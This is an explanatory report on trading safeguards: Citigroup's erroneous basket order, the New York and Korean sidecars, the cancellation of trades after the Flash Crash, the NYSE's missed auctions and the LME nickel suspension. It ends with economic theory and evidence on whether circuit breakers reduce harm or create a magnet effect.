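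The automatic controls stopped most of the basket, although some had poor settings. One control suspended an order if the share price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight of the orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

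The algorithm's schedule also limited the damage. The trader had chosen a strategy that divided each order into small parts and spread them over the rest of the day, so the market received only a fraction of the basket in the first 14 minutes. The same mistake could have done much more harm if the strategy had been designed to sell quickly.

Most of the human monitoring failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering team was answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other trading desks and checking the news to find the cause. A third team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

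The trader found the mistake almost by chance at 9:07, while checking that a colleague had recorded another trade correctly. There was a large and rapidly growing short position where there should have been a long one. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and about three minutes.

Citigroup's staff stopped their faulty orders in about a third of the time Knight's staff took. The Citigroup trader recognised the mistake as their own and knew which orders to cancel, while Knight's staff could not identify the source of the trades they were seeing. At both firms, people saw many signs of trouble well before anyone connected them to the cause.

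A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the entire incident, even if nobody understood what was happening. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but the bank had not installed it in London. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also found that a pre-set limit protects a firm only if changes to the limit are controlled. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders had changed one maximum order size 985 times without the required approval.

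The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the mistake, the bank had restored the 5% price control, lowered the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and imposed a hard block on London desk baskets worth more than $4 billion. The block would stop a repeat of the $444 billion basket, but it would still allow a basket 60 times as large as the trader intended if each order in it passed the other checks and someone again clicked through the warnings.

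## Halts aimed at program trading alone: the American and Korean sidecars

A sidecar delays only program trading, whereas price bands and market-wide halts stop people and computers alike. The NYSE had a sidecar from 1988 to 1999. South Korea still has one, and on its main stock market it triggered more often in 2026 than in the previous 24 years combined.

### The New York sidecar

Program trading got much of the blame for the 1987 crash, partly because arbitrage could spread a fall in index futures to shares, as it later did in the Flash Crash. The NYSE adopted Rule 80A in 1988 to limit such trading, and the sidecar became part of that rule.

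The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) describes how the sidecar worked:

1. It triggered if the main S&P 500 futures contract fell 12 points below its previous close before 3:25 p.m.
2. For the next five minutes, the exchange's system sent program traders' market orders to a separate file for each S&P 500 stock.
3. The system paired the buy and sell orders in each file. If a file held orders to sell 50,000 shares and buy 30,000, orders to sell 20,000 were left over.
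4. After five minutes, the exchange reported the leftover orders to the stock's specialist, the market maker who ran trading in it on the floor. The program orders could then execute.
5. If too few traders wanted the other side, trading in that stock halted.

The sidecar also barred traders from entering certain stop-loss orders for the rest of the day. Individual investors could still enter them for up to 2,099 shares.

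The SEC approved ending the sidecar on February 11, 1999. The NYSE had found that traders entered few program orders while a sidecar was in effect, so it had few orders to delay. The exchange also thought its other limits and halts made the sidecar unnecessary. SEC staff had found that the sidecar had no discernible effect on the market's fall on October 27, 1997, and none of the three comment letters defended the rule.

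By then, twelve points was only about 1% of the index, so the sidecar had become far more sensitive than an emergency rule needs to be. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, instead attributes the repeal to an SEC finding that halts could interfere with price discovery. The 1999 order does not contain that argument against the sidecar, but it does contain a related one about the collar, a second limit in Rule 80A.

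### The collar on index arbitrage

The collar restricted index arbitrage, which is arbitrage between index futures and the shares in the index. The NYSE proposed it in February 1990, after program trading during a market plunge the previous October angered the public. Most of the comment letters opposed it, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*.

The collar applied when the Dow had moved 50 points from its previous close, and it ended when the Dow came back to within 25 points of that close. In a falling market, arbitrageurs could sell S&P 500 stocks only at prices that did not push the stocks lower. If a stock had just slipped from $40.01 to $40.00, for example, an arbitrage program could not sell it for less than $40.01. The reverse restriction applied to buying in a rising market.

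This reduced index arbitrage considerably, but share and futures prices stayed linked. The gaps between them just took longer to close.

Like the first market-wide halts, the collar had a fixed point threshold, which became a smaller percentage of the Dow as share prices rose. By April 1998, 50 points was only about 0.6% of the index. The collar applied 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, sometimes more than once a day. The 1999 order replaced the 50-point threshold with a 2% threshold, which would have triggered the collar 42 times in 1998.

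The investment firm Neuberger Berman objected that a looser collar would bring more index arbitrage and bigger price swings, which would hurt small investors. CME and a group of large brokers wanted to abolish the collar. The SEC approved the looser version but doubted that even this was worth keeping. It saw little reason to single out index arbitrage, which keeps share and futures prices in line, and thought the restriction might cause those prices to diverge.

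The NYSE dropped the collar on October 25, 2007, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). The exchange had concluded that the collar neither reduced nor increased volatility, and that markets were as likely to reverse direction without it. The collar also covered only one strategy, while the number of other strategies had grown markedly in 20 years. The US therefore had no limit on program trading when the Flash Crash happened in 2010.

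### How the Korean rule works

South Korea introduced its sidecar in 1996. The current version dates from 2001, according to *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026). The two main groups of Korean shares have separate sidecars. The KOSPI tracks the main market, which includes large companies such as Samsung Electronics, and the KOSDAQ covers a smaller market with many technology companies.

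Each market also has its own halt for all trading, which takes effect at an 8% fall. The country's market operator, the Korea Exchange, runs all of these stops:

| | KOSPI sidecar | KOSDAQ sidecar | Halt of all trading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | KOSPI 200 futures move at least 5% | KOSDAQ 150 futures move at least 6% and the KOSDAQ 150 index at least 3% in the same direction | The market's main index falls at least 8% |
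| How long the move must last | One minute | One minute | One minute |
| What stops | Program orders in the direction of the move | Program orders in the direction of the move | All trading in that market |
| Length | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |

During a sidecar, individual investors' ordinary orders still go through, and futures keep trading. Traders can only cancel orders during a halt (성, 2026, *美 CPI 쇼크에 '휘청'⋯코스피·코스닥 나란히 '서킷 브레이커'*), so new buyers must wait for the auction that follows.

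The New York sidecar responded only to falls, but the Korean one also holds back buying programs in a fast rise. The KOSPI sidecar triggered on four trading days in a row in November 2026. It held back selling programs on November 20, 23 and 25, and buying programs on November 24 after a rise of more than 5%.

### The record year of 2026

Before 2026 the busiest year for sidecars was 2008, during the global financial crisis. Lee and Im give most of these counts:

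| Period | KOSPI sidecars | KOSDAQ sidecars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2008 | 26 | 19 |
| 2026, to July 30 | 43 | 29 |
| 2026, to September 23 | 49 | 32 |
| 2026, to November 25 | 62 | – |

The November figure comes from 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026), which puts the total for the previous 24 years at 60. 이데일리's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026) reports that sidecars were triggered in both markets again on December 4. The KOSPI's total for the year is now at least 63. Adding the triggers in news reports since September brings the KOSDAQ's total to at least 37.

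Halts of all trading also became common. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) calls the KOSPI halt of July 29 the eighth of the year. Yonhap counts the November 6 halt as the tenth, but 윤's *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴* (2026) counts it as the eleventh. NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 미 기술주 한파에 급락…동반 서킷브레이커* (2026) reports five KOSDAQ halts by October 15. The United States had none in the same period, although its threshold is slightly lower.

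On October 15, sidecars triggered in both markets soon after the open. Prices kept falling, and all trading stopped in the KOSDAQ at 12:23 p.m. and in the KOSPI at 12:38. The chair of the Financial Services Commission, Korea's main financial regulator, then called an emergency meeting for 2:30 p.m., according to NewsTomato's *(단독)양대 증시 서킷브레이커에 금융위 긴급회의…이억원 직접 주재* (2026). Under the exchange's timetable, normal trading would have resumed in both markets more than an hour before the meeting.

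### November 6: the halt came first

The KOSPI closed at 5,383.80 on November 5. The next morning's trigger for a halt was therefore:

5,383.80 × 0.92 ≈ 4,953.1

The US sell-off after the midterm elections, driven by fears of tighter regulation of AI data centres, had come overnight. This timeline combines reports by 윤, Yonhap and Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The times marked with an asterisk follow from the length of each stop:

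| Time (a.m., Seoul) | Event | KOSPI compared with previous close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | The market opens | −2.24% |
| About 9:03 | All KOSPI trading halts | More than 8% down |
| 9:08 | The halt continues | −8.55% |
| About 9:23* | The reopening auction begins | – |
| About 9:33* | Normal trading resumes | – |
| 9:34 | The sidecar holds back selling programs | – |
| 9:39* | The sidecar ends | – |
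| 9:48 | Trading continues | −7.79% |

The index had to stay at least 8% down for a minute before the halt, so the fall from −2.24% to −8% took about two minutes. The sidecar has a lower threshold, and on October 15 it triggered hours before the halts. This time it triggered only after all trading had been halted, about a minute after normal trading resumed. That was probably close to the earliest moment the rule allowed.

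The KOSPI recovered a little and closed 6.02% down, according to 윤 (2026), in *'검은 금요일' 5000선 간신히 지킨 코스피⋯외국인 2.8조 '팔자'*. But foreign investors' net sales grew from about 250 billion won at 9:48 to about 2.77 trillion won by the close, so more than 90% of their net selling came after both stops had ended. The index rose anyway because Korean institutions and individuals bought what foreigners sold. They may have used the halt to decide that shares were cheap, or they might have bought at those prices anyway.

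### The dispute in Korea

The most common criticism is that shares often keep falling after a sidecar. On July 28 and 29, as on October 15, a sidecar in early trading came before a market-wide halt. Lee reports several possible reasons: five minutes may be too short to change investors' minds, orders may build up during the suspension and then arrive all at once, and a magnet effect may occur before the sidecar triggers.

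By July 30 the KOSPI had had 43 sidecars but only eight or nine halts, so at least 34 sidecars were not followed by a halt. These counts make the sidecar look less ineffective than those three days do, but they don't show that it worked. Some sidecars held back buying programs, and after others the market might have stopped falling anyway.

The Korea Exchange says the sidecar's main purpose is to stop sudden shocks from passing between the futures and share markets, and it has rejected abolition for now. 박 (2026), in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*, reports this defence alongside experts' calls to repeal the sidecar or redesign it for algorithmic trading. The exchange has a point, since a rule meant to slow the spread of a shock can succeed even if prices keep falling. Shin Se-don, an economist whom Lee interviewed, considers the July sell-off an inevitable correction of an overheated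 market, not a failure of the sidecar.

But the exchange's argument depends on program trading being the main way price changes pass between the two markets. In New York, share and futures prices stayed linked even when the collar reduced index arbitrage. On November 6, investors in Seoul already knew about the plunge in US technology shares and had reason to sell whether or not Korean futures fell.

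Im also points out that the sidecar alone makes it hard to tell a real danger to the market from a brief gap between futures and share prices, or from the effect of one large program trade. Frequent triggers also make it less useful as a warning. The business professor Seo Ji-yong argues in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다* (2026) that investors may come to ignore an alarm that rings every other day.

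One alternative, used in Hong Kong, is to limit prices for every trader, so nobody has to decide which orders count as program trading. When a major stock is about to trade too far from its price five minutes earlier, it can trade only within a fixed price band for the next five minutes. In late November, Korea's trigger was still a 5% move lasting one minute, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

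### Why the United States kept only the price limits

A limit on program trading needs a definition of program trading, unlike a price limit, which needs only a reference price and a percentage. In 1999, large member brokers complained that the NYSE's definition of index arbitrage could cover trades that few people would call arbitrage. The problem grew as computers handled more of the trading. A high-frequency trader may use computers for every order, but under these rules an order for a single stock is not program trading.

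During the Flash Crash, E-mini futures were down more than 5% for several minutes, so a sidecar with the Korean threshold would have triggered. It would have delayed arbitrageurs selling baskets of shares, but not the fund company's program, which sold futures, or retail investors' stop-loss orders. Price bands, by contrast, apply to every order in a stock, no matter who or what placed it.

A sidecar gives people a few minutes to trade without competing against program orders, a possible advantage that the United States gave up. A US trading pause stops people and programs alike, and the programs are still faster when trading resumes. Korea's sidecar lasts five minutes, and program trading then resumes whether or not anyone has worked out why prices moved.

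## Decisions still left to people: cancelling trades, calling halts and suspending markets

Price bands, market-wide halts and sidecars all trigger at numbers that someone chose in advance. Exchange officials and regulators also have powers that depend on their own judgement. The main ones in the US stock market are:

| Power | Who decides | What it stops | What it can undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
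| Cancelling clearly erroneous trades | Exchange officials, sometimes from several exchanges together | Nothing | Completed trades at prices far from the market |
| Regulatory halt | Officials at the exchange that lists the stock | Trading in that stock on every venue | Nothing |
| SEC suspension | The SEC, with the president's agreement if it covers a whole exchange | One stock for up to ten business days, or a whole exchange for up to 90 days | Nothing |

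Only cancellation can reverse harm that has already happened, and it has caused the most disputes.

### Choosing a cut-off after the crash

After the market closed on May 6, 2010, the exchanges and FINRA decided to cancel Flash Crash trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at 2:40. If a stock's last price at 2:40 was $40, they cancelled a sale at $16.00 but not one at $16.01. Anyone who had sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 had to accept the loss, because that price was only 36% below the stock's last price at 2:40.

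The cut-off mattered to buyers too. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15 during the crash and sold them at $38 a few minutes later, for a profit of $23,000. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it does not own. Buying them back at $40 leaves it with a $2,000 loss. A firm that cannot predict the cut-off therefore has a reason to stop buying just when sellers most need buyers. Many traders told CFTC and SEC staff afterwards that this kind of uncertainty affected their willingness to trade, and complained that the process behind the 60% figure had not been transparent.

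Within weeks, the exchanges proposed replacing much of this discretion with fixed thresholds. Nasdaq's version appears in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2010):

| Event | Distance from the reference price at which Nasdaq cancels a trade |
| --- | --- |
| A pause in one stock priced up to $25 | 10% |
| A pause in one stock priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
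| A pause in one stock priced above $50 | 3% |
| Extreme trades in 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% |

For a single-stock pause, the reference price is the price that triggered the pause. When an event involves 20 or more stocks, officials still work with other exchanges to choose the period to review and the earlier prices to measure from, and traders cannot appeal. Nasdaq's officials also kept some freedom to depart from the thresholds when the exchange's own systems malfunctioned, but Nasdaq removed wording that might have covered a malfunction at a trading firm. The SEC approved the new rules that September.

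When software at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned in August 2012, exchanges cancelled trades only in six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to bear the rest of its losses, which nearly ruined it. But cancelling all the trades would have taken money from traders who had dealt with Knight in good faith, mostly at close to normal prices, and given other brokers less reason to test their software.

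Price bands have since made these decisions rarer by blocking most extreme trades before they happen. They cannot block them when the bands are wrong, as in June 2024, or when trading starts before there are any bands.

### Halting a stock on purpose

Listing exchanges usually call regulatory halts when a company is about to release important news, or when they want the company to explain something. Staff decide when investors have had enough time and information for trading to resume. According to the SEC, exchanges must also reject new orders during an overnight halt, when a stock cannot reopen until the session ends.

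The SEC's own suspensions are slower and usually concern missing or unreliable information about a company. In March 2020, for example, it suspended trading in Zoom Technologies for ten business days, partly because investors were confusing this tiny company with the video-calling firm Zoom. Both powers suit problems that last for hours or days, provided officials understand what has gone wrong, but they are little use against a crash that lasts five minutes.

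### January 24, 2023: the missing auctions

On January 24, 2023, the NYSE skipped the opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The exchange normally opens each listed stock with an auction, whose price is the starting point for the day's price bands. Staff did not understand what had gone wrong for the first 39 minutes of trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), a settlement order whose findings the NYSE neither admitted nor denied, traces the failure to the night before.

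Staff had turned on the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they mistakenly sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. An automatic check at about 11:00 p.m. failed because the maintenance was incomplete and the backup was still on. Staff assumed the incomplete maintenance was the only reason and marked the check as passed.

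The backup then sent the central data feed a quote with a price of zero for each of the 2,824 securities. The NYSE normally sends no quotes before its auctions, so its software treated these quotes as a sign that the auctions had already taken place. Staff noticed that both systems were running, and at 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the main system. The restart erased the false information, but another NYSE system had stored a copy and sent it back. By 3:33 a.m. staff thought they had fixed everything.

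| Time (a.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9:30 | 2,824 securities start trading without an auction, and 84 soon enter trading pauses |
| 9:48 | The NYSE announces "STATUS: NORMAL" |
| 9:50 | The SEC contacts the NYSE, which attributes the pauses to a client's quotes |
| 10:09 | Staff discover that some auctions did not take place |
| 10:21 | The NYSE tells its members |
| 10:53 | Staff still do not know how many securities missed their auctions |

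Without auctions, the first trades matched whatever orders were left in the book. Some of these trades were far from the market price, and the price bands formed around them. As with the mispriced ETFs of August 2015, these bands kept traders from moving prices straight back to normal, so pauses in the worst-affected stocks were inevitable.

Staff quickly investigated the 84 pauses and confirmed that quotes had stayed at the bands long enough to trigger them. This showed that the automatic system had followed its rule, but not that the bands were set at the right prices. Staff also monitored whether each stock was open for trading, and all of them were, but nobody had thought to monitor whether an auction had opened them.

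The NYSE used its clearly erroneous trade rules to reverse the worst trades. Bloomberg's *NYSE says certain orders will be canceled after system issue* (2023) explains that the exchange published a price range for each affected security and cancelled trades outside that range that had taken place before the bands appeared. There were 4,341 such trades in 251 securities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE glitch caused by manual error in disaster recovery program*. The exchange processed most of the cancellations that day and planned to finish the next day. It also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant to exclude them from the day's high and low prices (exchange statement, published by Markets Media, 2023).

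Until then, traders could not be sure their orders had been filled at correct prices, as Reuters' *NYSE glitch leads to busted trades, prompts investigation* (2023) reported. Cancellation did not settle every loss. The NYSE paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed trading losses, and in March 2026 the SEC fined it $9 million. The exchange now checks that each auction has taken place, and a second person must approve any decision to mark a failed check as passed.

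### March 8, 2022: nickel at $100,000

At the NYSE, people made a mistake and later used their discretion to undo some of the damage. At the London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, staff switched off the automatic limits on the nickel price during its fastest rise in history. Senior managers then closed the market and cancelled the day's trades.

The rise was caused by a short squeeze, not a faulty algorithm. Several companies, including the Chinese nickel user Tsingshan, had large short positions, which lose money when the price goes up. Nickel became more expensive after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Traders with short positions then had to buy nickel contracts to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further and forced others to buy. Many of the positions were in private contracts that the LME could not see.

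The squeeze also threatened the exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, which guarantees every trade. It collects deposits, known as margin, from the exchange's members and requires more as a member's losses grow. On March 7 it called for about $7 billion, and several members paid late.

The LME had two kinds of price band. The dynamic band limited the jump from one order to the next, and the static band limited the movement over a longer period, about an hour. Staff could widen the bands or switch them off. The FCA's March 2025 penalty notice gives most of this timeline, in London time:

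| Time | Nickel price per tonne | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 7, 1:00 a.m. | $29,770 | Trading opens |
| From about 1:47 a.m. | Rising | Hong Kong staff widen the static band from $2,350 to $6,000 in several steps |
| 4:00 p.m. | About $48,000 | A committee in London decides against a price limit |
| 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Trading closes |
| March 8, 1:00 a.m. | Just under $50,000 | Trading reopens |
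| By 3:38 a.m. | About $54,000 | Hong Kong staff widen the dynamic band from $470 to $540 |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Hong Kong staff switch off both bands |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | Trading continues without bands |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 7:30 a.m. | About $80,000 | Senior managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
| 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | Trading stops |
| 12:05 p.m. | – | The LME announces that it is cancelling the day's trades |

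### Why the night staff switched off the bands

A team in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched the market overnight. The LME had trained them to look for mistaken orders and technical faults, and to let genuine trades go through. When the bands rejected orders on March 8, traders phoned and e-mailed to complain. The staff could see that these traders meant to pay the prices they were offering, so they thought the bands were blocking genuine trades.

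Switching off the bands was also an established practice, though it was not in any written policy. LME staff had done it in volatile copper and tin markets since 2021. London staff did it several times on March 7 and warned in their handover e-mail that it might happen again overnight. The Hong Kong team was careful about it. On March 7 it hesitated to switch off the bands because it might then miss a mistaken order. On March 8, an hour before switching them off, it suggested creating a wider setting so that it would not have to.

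The team had also asked London whether the LME should pause trading. The Shanghai Futures Exchange's circuit breaker had stopped nickel trading there after a 12% rise on March 7, and did so again the next day. London replied, "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe".

Only senior managers in London could suspend the market. They had discussed doing so on March 7, and that evening they assured the FCA and a worried member that they would keep watching. But they went to sleep, and nobody told the Hong Kong team watching the market overnight about their concerns. The team could switch off the bands that automatically limited prices, but it could not stop trading. It sent its price alerts to mailboxes that nobody read at night. It had the managers' phone numbers but did not call, because it regarded switching off the bands as routine.

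Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 a.m. and checked the price, according to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). By 5:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly. Senior managers did not learn that the price bands had been switched off until about March 9, and the LME did not tell the FCA until May 19.

The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, its first penalty against a UK exchange. The LME accepted that the price had risen faster than it otherwise would have, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*. It also stressed that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025).

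Both points are fair. The static band would have allowed a rise of about $6,000 an hour. Over the 79 minutes from 4:49 to 6:08, that comes to:

$6,000 × 79/60 = $7,900

The price would then have been about $68,000 at 6:08 instead of $101,365. LME Clear calculated that if the price rose from the previous close of $48,078 to about $80,000, members would owe an extra $19.7 billion in margin. If margin grew in proportion to the price rise, they would still have owed about $12 billion extra at $68,000. The bands could have given managers more time, but they would not have ended the squeeze.

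### Cancelling a night's trading

At 9:00 a.m., 45 minutes after trading stopped, Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives from the LME and LME Clear met to decide what to do about the trades from that morning. The Court of Appeal describes the options:

| Option | Main objection |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the trades and base margin on their prices | Members would owe $19.75 billion, and at least five would probably default |
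| Keep the trades and base margin on the previous close | LME Clear might hold too little money to cover its risks |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | Traders would be bound by deals they had not agreed to |
| Cancel the trades | Traders who had sold at high prices would lose their profits |

The executives feared that defaults would spread. LME Clear takes over a defaulting member's positions, so it would eventually have had to buy nickel to close the short ones. That would have raised the price and caused more defaults, a cycle that LME Clear's chief executive called a "death spiral".

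Chamberlain chose to cancel trades. Nobody at the meeting could identify when trading had become disorderly, so the LME cancelled every trade since midnight. These included trades at around $50,000 from the start of the session, nearly five hours before Chamberlain thought the market was disorderly. The LME let the trades of March 7 stand, even though the price had risen by about two-thirds that day.

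The cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion, according to the High Court in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), while the FCA puts the figure at $13.4 billion. The investment firm Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street both sued. Elliott said it lost profits of $456 million, and Jane Street claimed $15 million.

They argued that the LME should have consulted traders before cancelling the trades. They also argued that Chamberlain should have found out why the price had risen and that staff had switched off the bands. The High Court rejected both arguments in November 2023. It held that Chamberlain did not need to know these things to conclude that the market was disorderly, and that the decision was too urgent to require consultation.

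Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024. The judges said that Elliott's staff "should have realized" the exchange could halt the transactions, according to Bloomberg's *Elliott Loses UK Appeal Over LME's Nickel Market Shutdown* (2024). The court accepted Elliott's argument that its agreements counted as property, but held that they had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the LME's *Judicial review*.

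In these rulings, the courts found the cancellation lawful but did not decide whether it was the best choice. They gave the LME more latitude because the situation was urgent, though the LME's own handling of events that night had added to the urgency. The Court of Appeal also described the bands as only a check for mistaken trades, as the Hong Kong team had treated them. Five months later, the FCA concluded that the static band was also meant to slow sudden price movements caused by genuine trades.

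### The price of discretion

The nickel case is a strong argument for letting people decide. A fixed rule could have stopped trading, as in Shanghai, but it took people to weigh the losses of traders like Elliott against the danger of several members defaulting at once. After the cancellation, members met that day's margin call without defaults. The LME might have avoided defaults another way, but its executives had good reason to fear them.

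The people with discretion were also slow to act. Chamberlain thought the market was disorderly at 5:50 a.m., but trading continued for another 2 hours and 25 minutes. Elliott made its last trade at 8:07 and Jane Street at 8:14, and neither learned until just after noon that the LME was cancelling their trades. An earlier suspension would have left fewer trades to cancel.

Any cut-off, whether 60% or midnight, also treats similar traders differently. If officials choose the cut-off afterwards, they may already know who will gain. The claimants accused the LME of favouring one group of traders over another, but the High Court found that the exchange had acted in the interest of the market as a whole. No one took formal notes at the meetings, so the court had to rely largely on executives' memories and e-mails.

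Traders may also become less willing to use a market whose officials can cancel their trades. Jane Street argued that traders should be able to trust that deals made in good faith will stand (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Fastmarkets says in *UK Financial Conduct Authority opens investigation into LME's March 2022 suspension* that the suspension led to low liquidity and wild price swings in nickel. That fits Jane Street's argument, but the war, the squeeze and the week-long closure could each also have driven traders away, so it is hard to say how much the cancellations contributed.

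The LME kept its power to cancel trades but came to rely less on decisions made during a crisis. On March 7 its committee had rejected an immediate price limit, partly because it wanted more time to prepare the rules. When nickel trading resumed on March 16, the price could move no more than 15% a day. The LME did not reopen nickel trading during Asian hours until March 2023.

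## Do halts reduce the harm? Theory, measurements and markets without them

Economists have argued since the 1987 crash about whether trading halts reduce harm. A halt can give buyers time to come back, but it also stops people who need to sell, and some of them may rush to sell before it starts. An earlier halt therefore might not have reduced the harm on March 8, 2022, when the nickel market traded for more than three hours without price bands.

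### How a halt can bring buyers back

In a fast market, buyers do not know what price they will get. Suppose a share is worth $40 and its price has dropped to $36. A buyer who sends a market order hopes to gain $4 a share, but the price may have bounced to $41 by the time the order arrives. A limit order at $36 avoids that risk, but it is most likely to execute if the price keeps falling, perhaps because of bad news the buyer has not heard. These risks keep some buyers out of the market when the share is cheap.

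Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, modelled how problems of this kind can turn a large wave of selling into a crash. They argued that a well-designed circuit breaker might help the market absorb the selling. During a halt, traders can enter orders, see an estimated reopening price and change those orders before anything trades.

Connault counted the new orders that reached Nasdaq and NYSE Arca in each second of the halt of March 9, 2020. Nasdaq began publishing information about its reopening auction at 9:44:13, ten minutes into the halt, and new orders peaked at that moment. NYSE Arca had published such information from the start and had no similar peak. At least some traders seem to have been waiting for price information, not just for time to pass. Programs may have sent most of these orders, though Connault also noticed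 bursts of cancellations that looked like human decisions.

A halt can also help investors who have borrowed money. When prices fall, brokers ask these customers for larger deposits and may sell their shares if they do not pay. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government, Subrahmanyam explains that a halt gives customers time to find the money, which could prevent some forced sales. A five-second pause is too short for that.

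These arguments work best when the fall is temporary. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, distinguishes price changes caused by new information from those caused by sentiment or a sudden need for cash. If a company's only factory has burned down, its share price should fall, and a halt just delays the fall.

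### How a threshold can cause early selling

A circuit breaker can affect the market even if it never triggers. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) set out the theory behind the magnet effect, in which traders who fear a halt may trade earlier and so can make price movements larger.

Suppose a fund's shares closed at $100 yesterday and trade at $94 now, and trading will stop for the rest of the day if the price reaches $93. Ann and Ben each need to sell 1,000 shares today. A sale of that size lowers the price by 60 cents, and buyers push the price back up within an hour.

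Without the threshold, Ann sells and the price dips to $93.40. Ben waits an hour and sells when it is back at $94. The price never falls below $93.40.

With the threshold, Ben sees after Ann's sale that the price is only 40 cents away from a halt. If he sells immediately, he gets about 60 cents a share less than if he waits, or $600 in total. But if trading stops before he sells, he will miss a payment, which will cost him $3,000. Let *p* be the chance of a halt in the next hour. Ben should sell immediately if:

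*p* × $3,000 > $600, or *p* > 20%

If he does, the price drops to $92.80 and trading stops. The halt happens because Ben feared a halt, although neither of them has learned anything new about the fund.

The magnet effect should be strongest for thresholds that close the market for the day and weakest for short pauses. If a five-minute halt would cost Ben $100, he would not give up $600 to avoid it, even if he were certain that it was coming.

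The prospect of a halt can also discourage buyers. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) modelled a market with two groups of investors who disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists normally borrow to buy more shares, which is safe only if they can sell when the price falls. They cannot sell once the market closes, so they have to sell shares beforehand to pay off their loans. The price must then fall to what the pessimists are willing to pay. Because investors anticipate this, the price is lower and less stable well before it reaches the threshold.

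The effect is stronger when the pessimists own only a small part of the market. In normal times the price then mostly reflects the optimists' view, so it has further to fall when the pessimists start to set it.

In this model, a tight threshold also makes very large daily price ranges rarer but medium-sized ones more common, so it can look successful or harmful depending on the measure. The model also implies that regulators will underestimate how often a 5% threshold will trigger if they count how often the market fell 5% in a day before there were halts, because nobody was rushing to sell ahead of one then.

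The model leaves out the uncertainty about prices that makes halts useful in Greenwald and Stein's account, so it can show the harm a halt does but not whether that harm outweighs the benefits. A halt in the model also lasts until the end of the trading period, which makes it more like the US halt after a 20% fall than the 15-minute halts after falls of 7% and 13%.

### Measuring the magnet effect

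Researchers can test for early selling most easily in laboratory markets, which they can run with and without a halt. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) ran nine such markets, some with a rule that closed trading, some with a temporary halt and some with no interruption. Participants who faced a closure traded earlier, as the theory predicts, but prices were no further from the asset's true value than in the other markets, and trading profits did not change.

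The best evidence of a magnet effect in real trading near the US market-wide thresholds comes from E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020. In the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that their data supported the model. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading increased and sharp drops became more likely. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the rise in volatility also accelerated near the threshold. However, a market that has already fallen 6% is usually reacting to bad news and would probably be volatile even without a threshold nearby.

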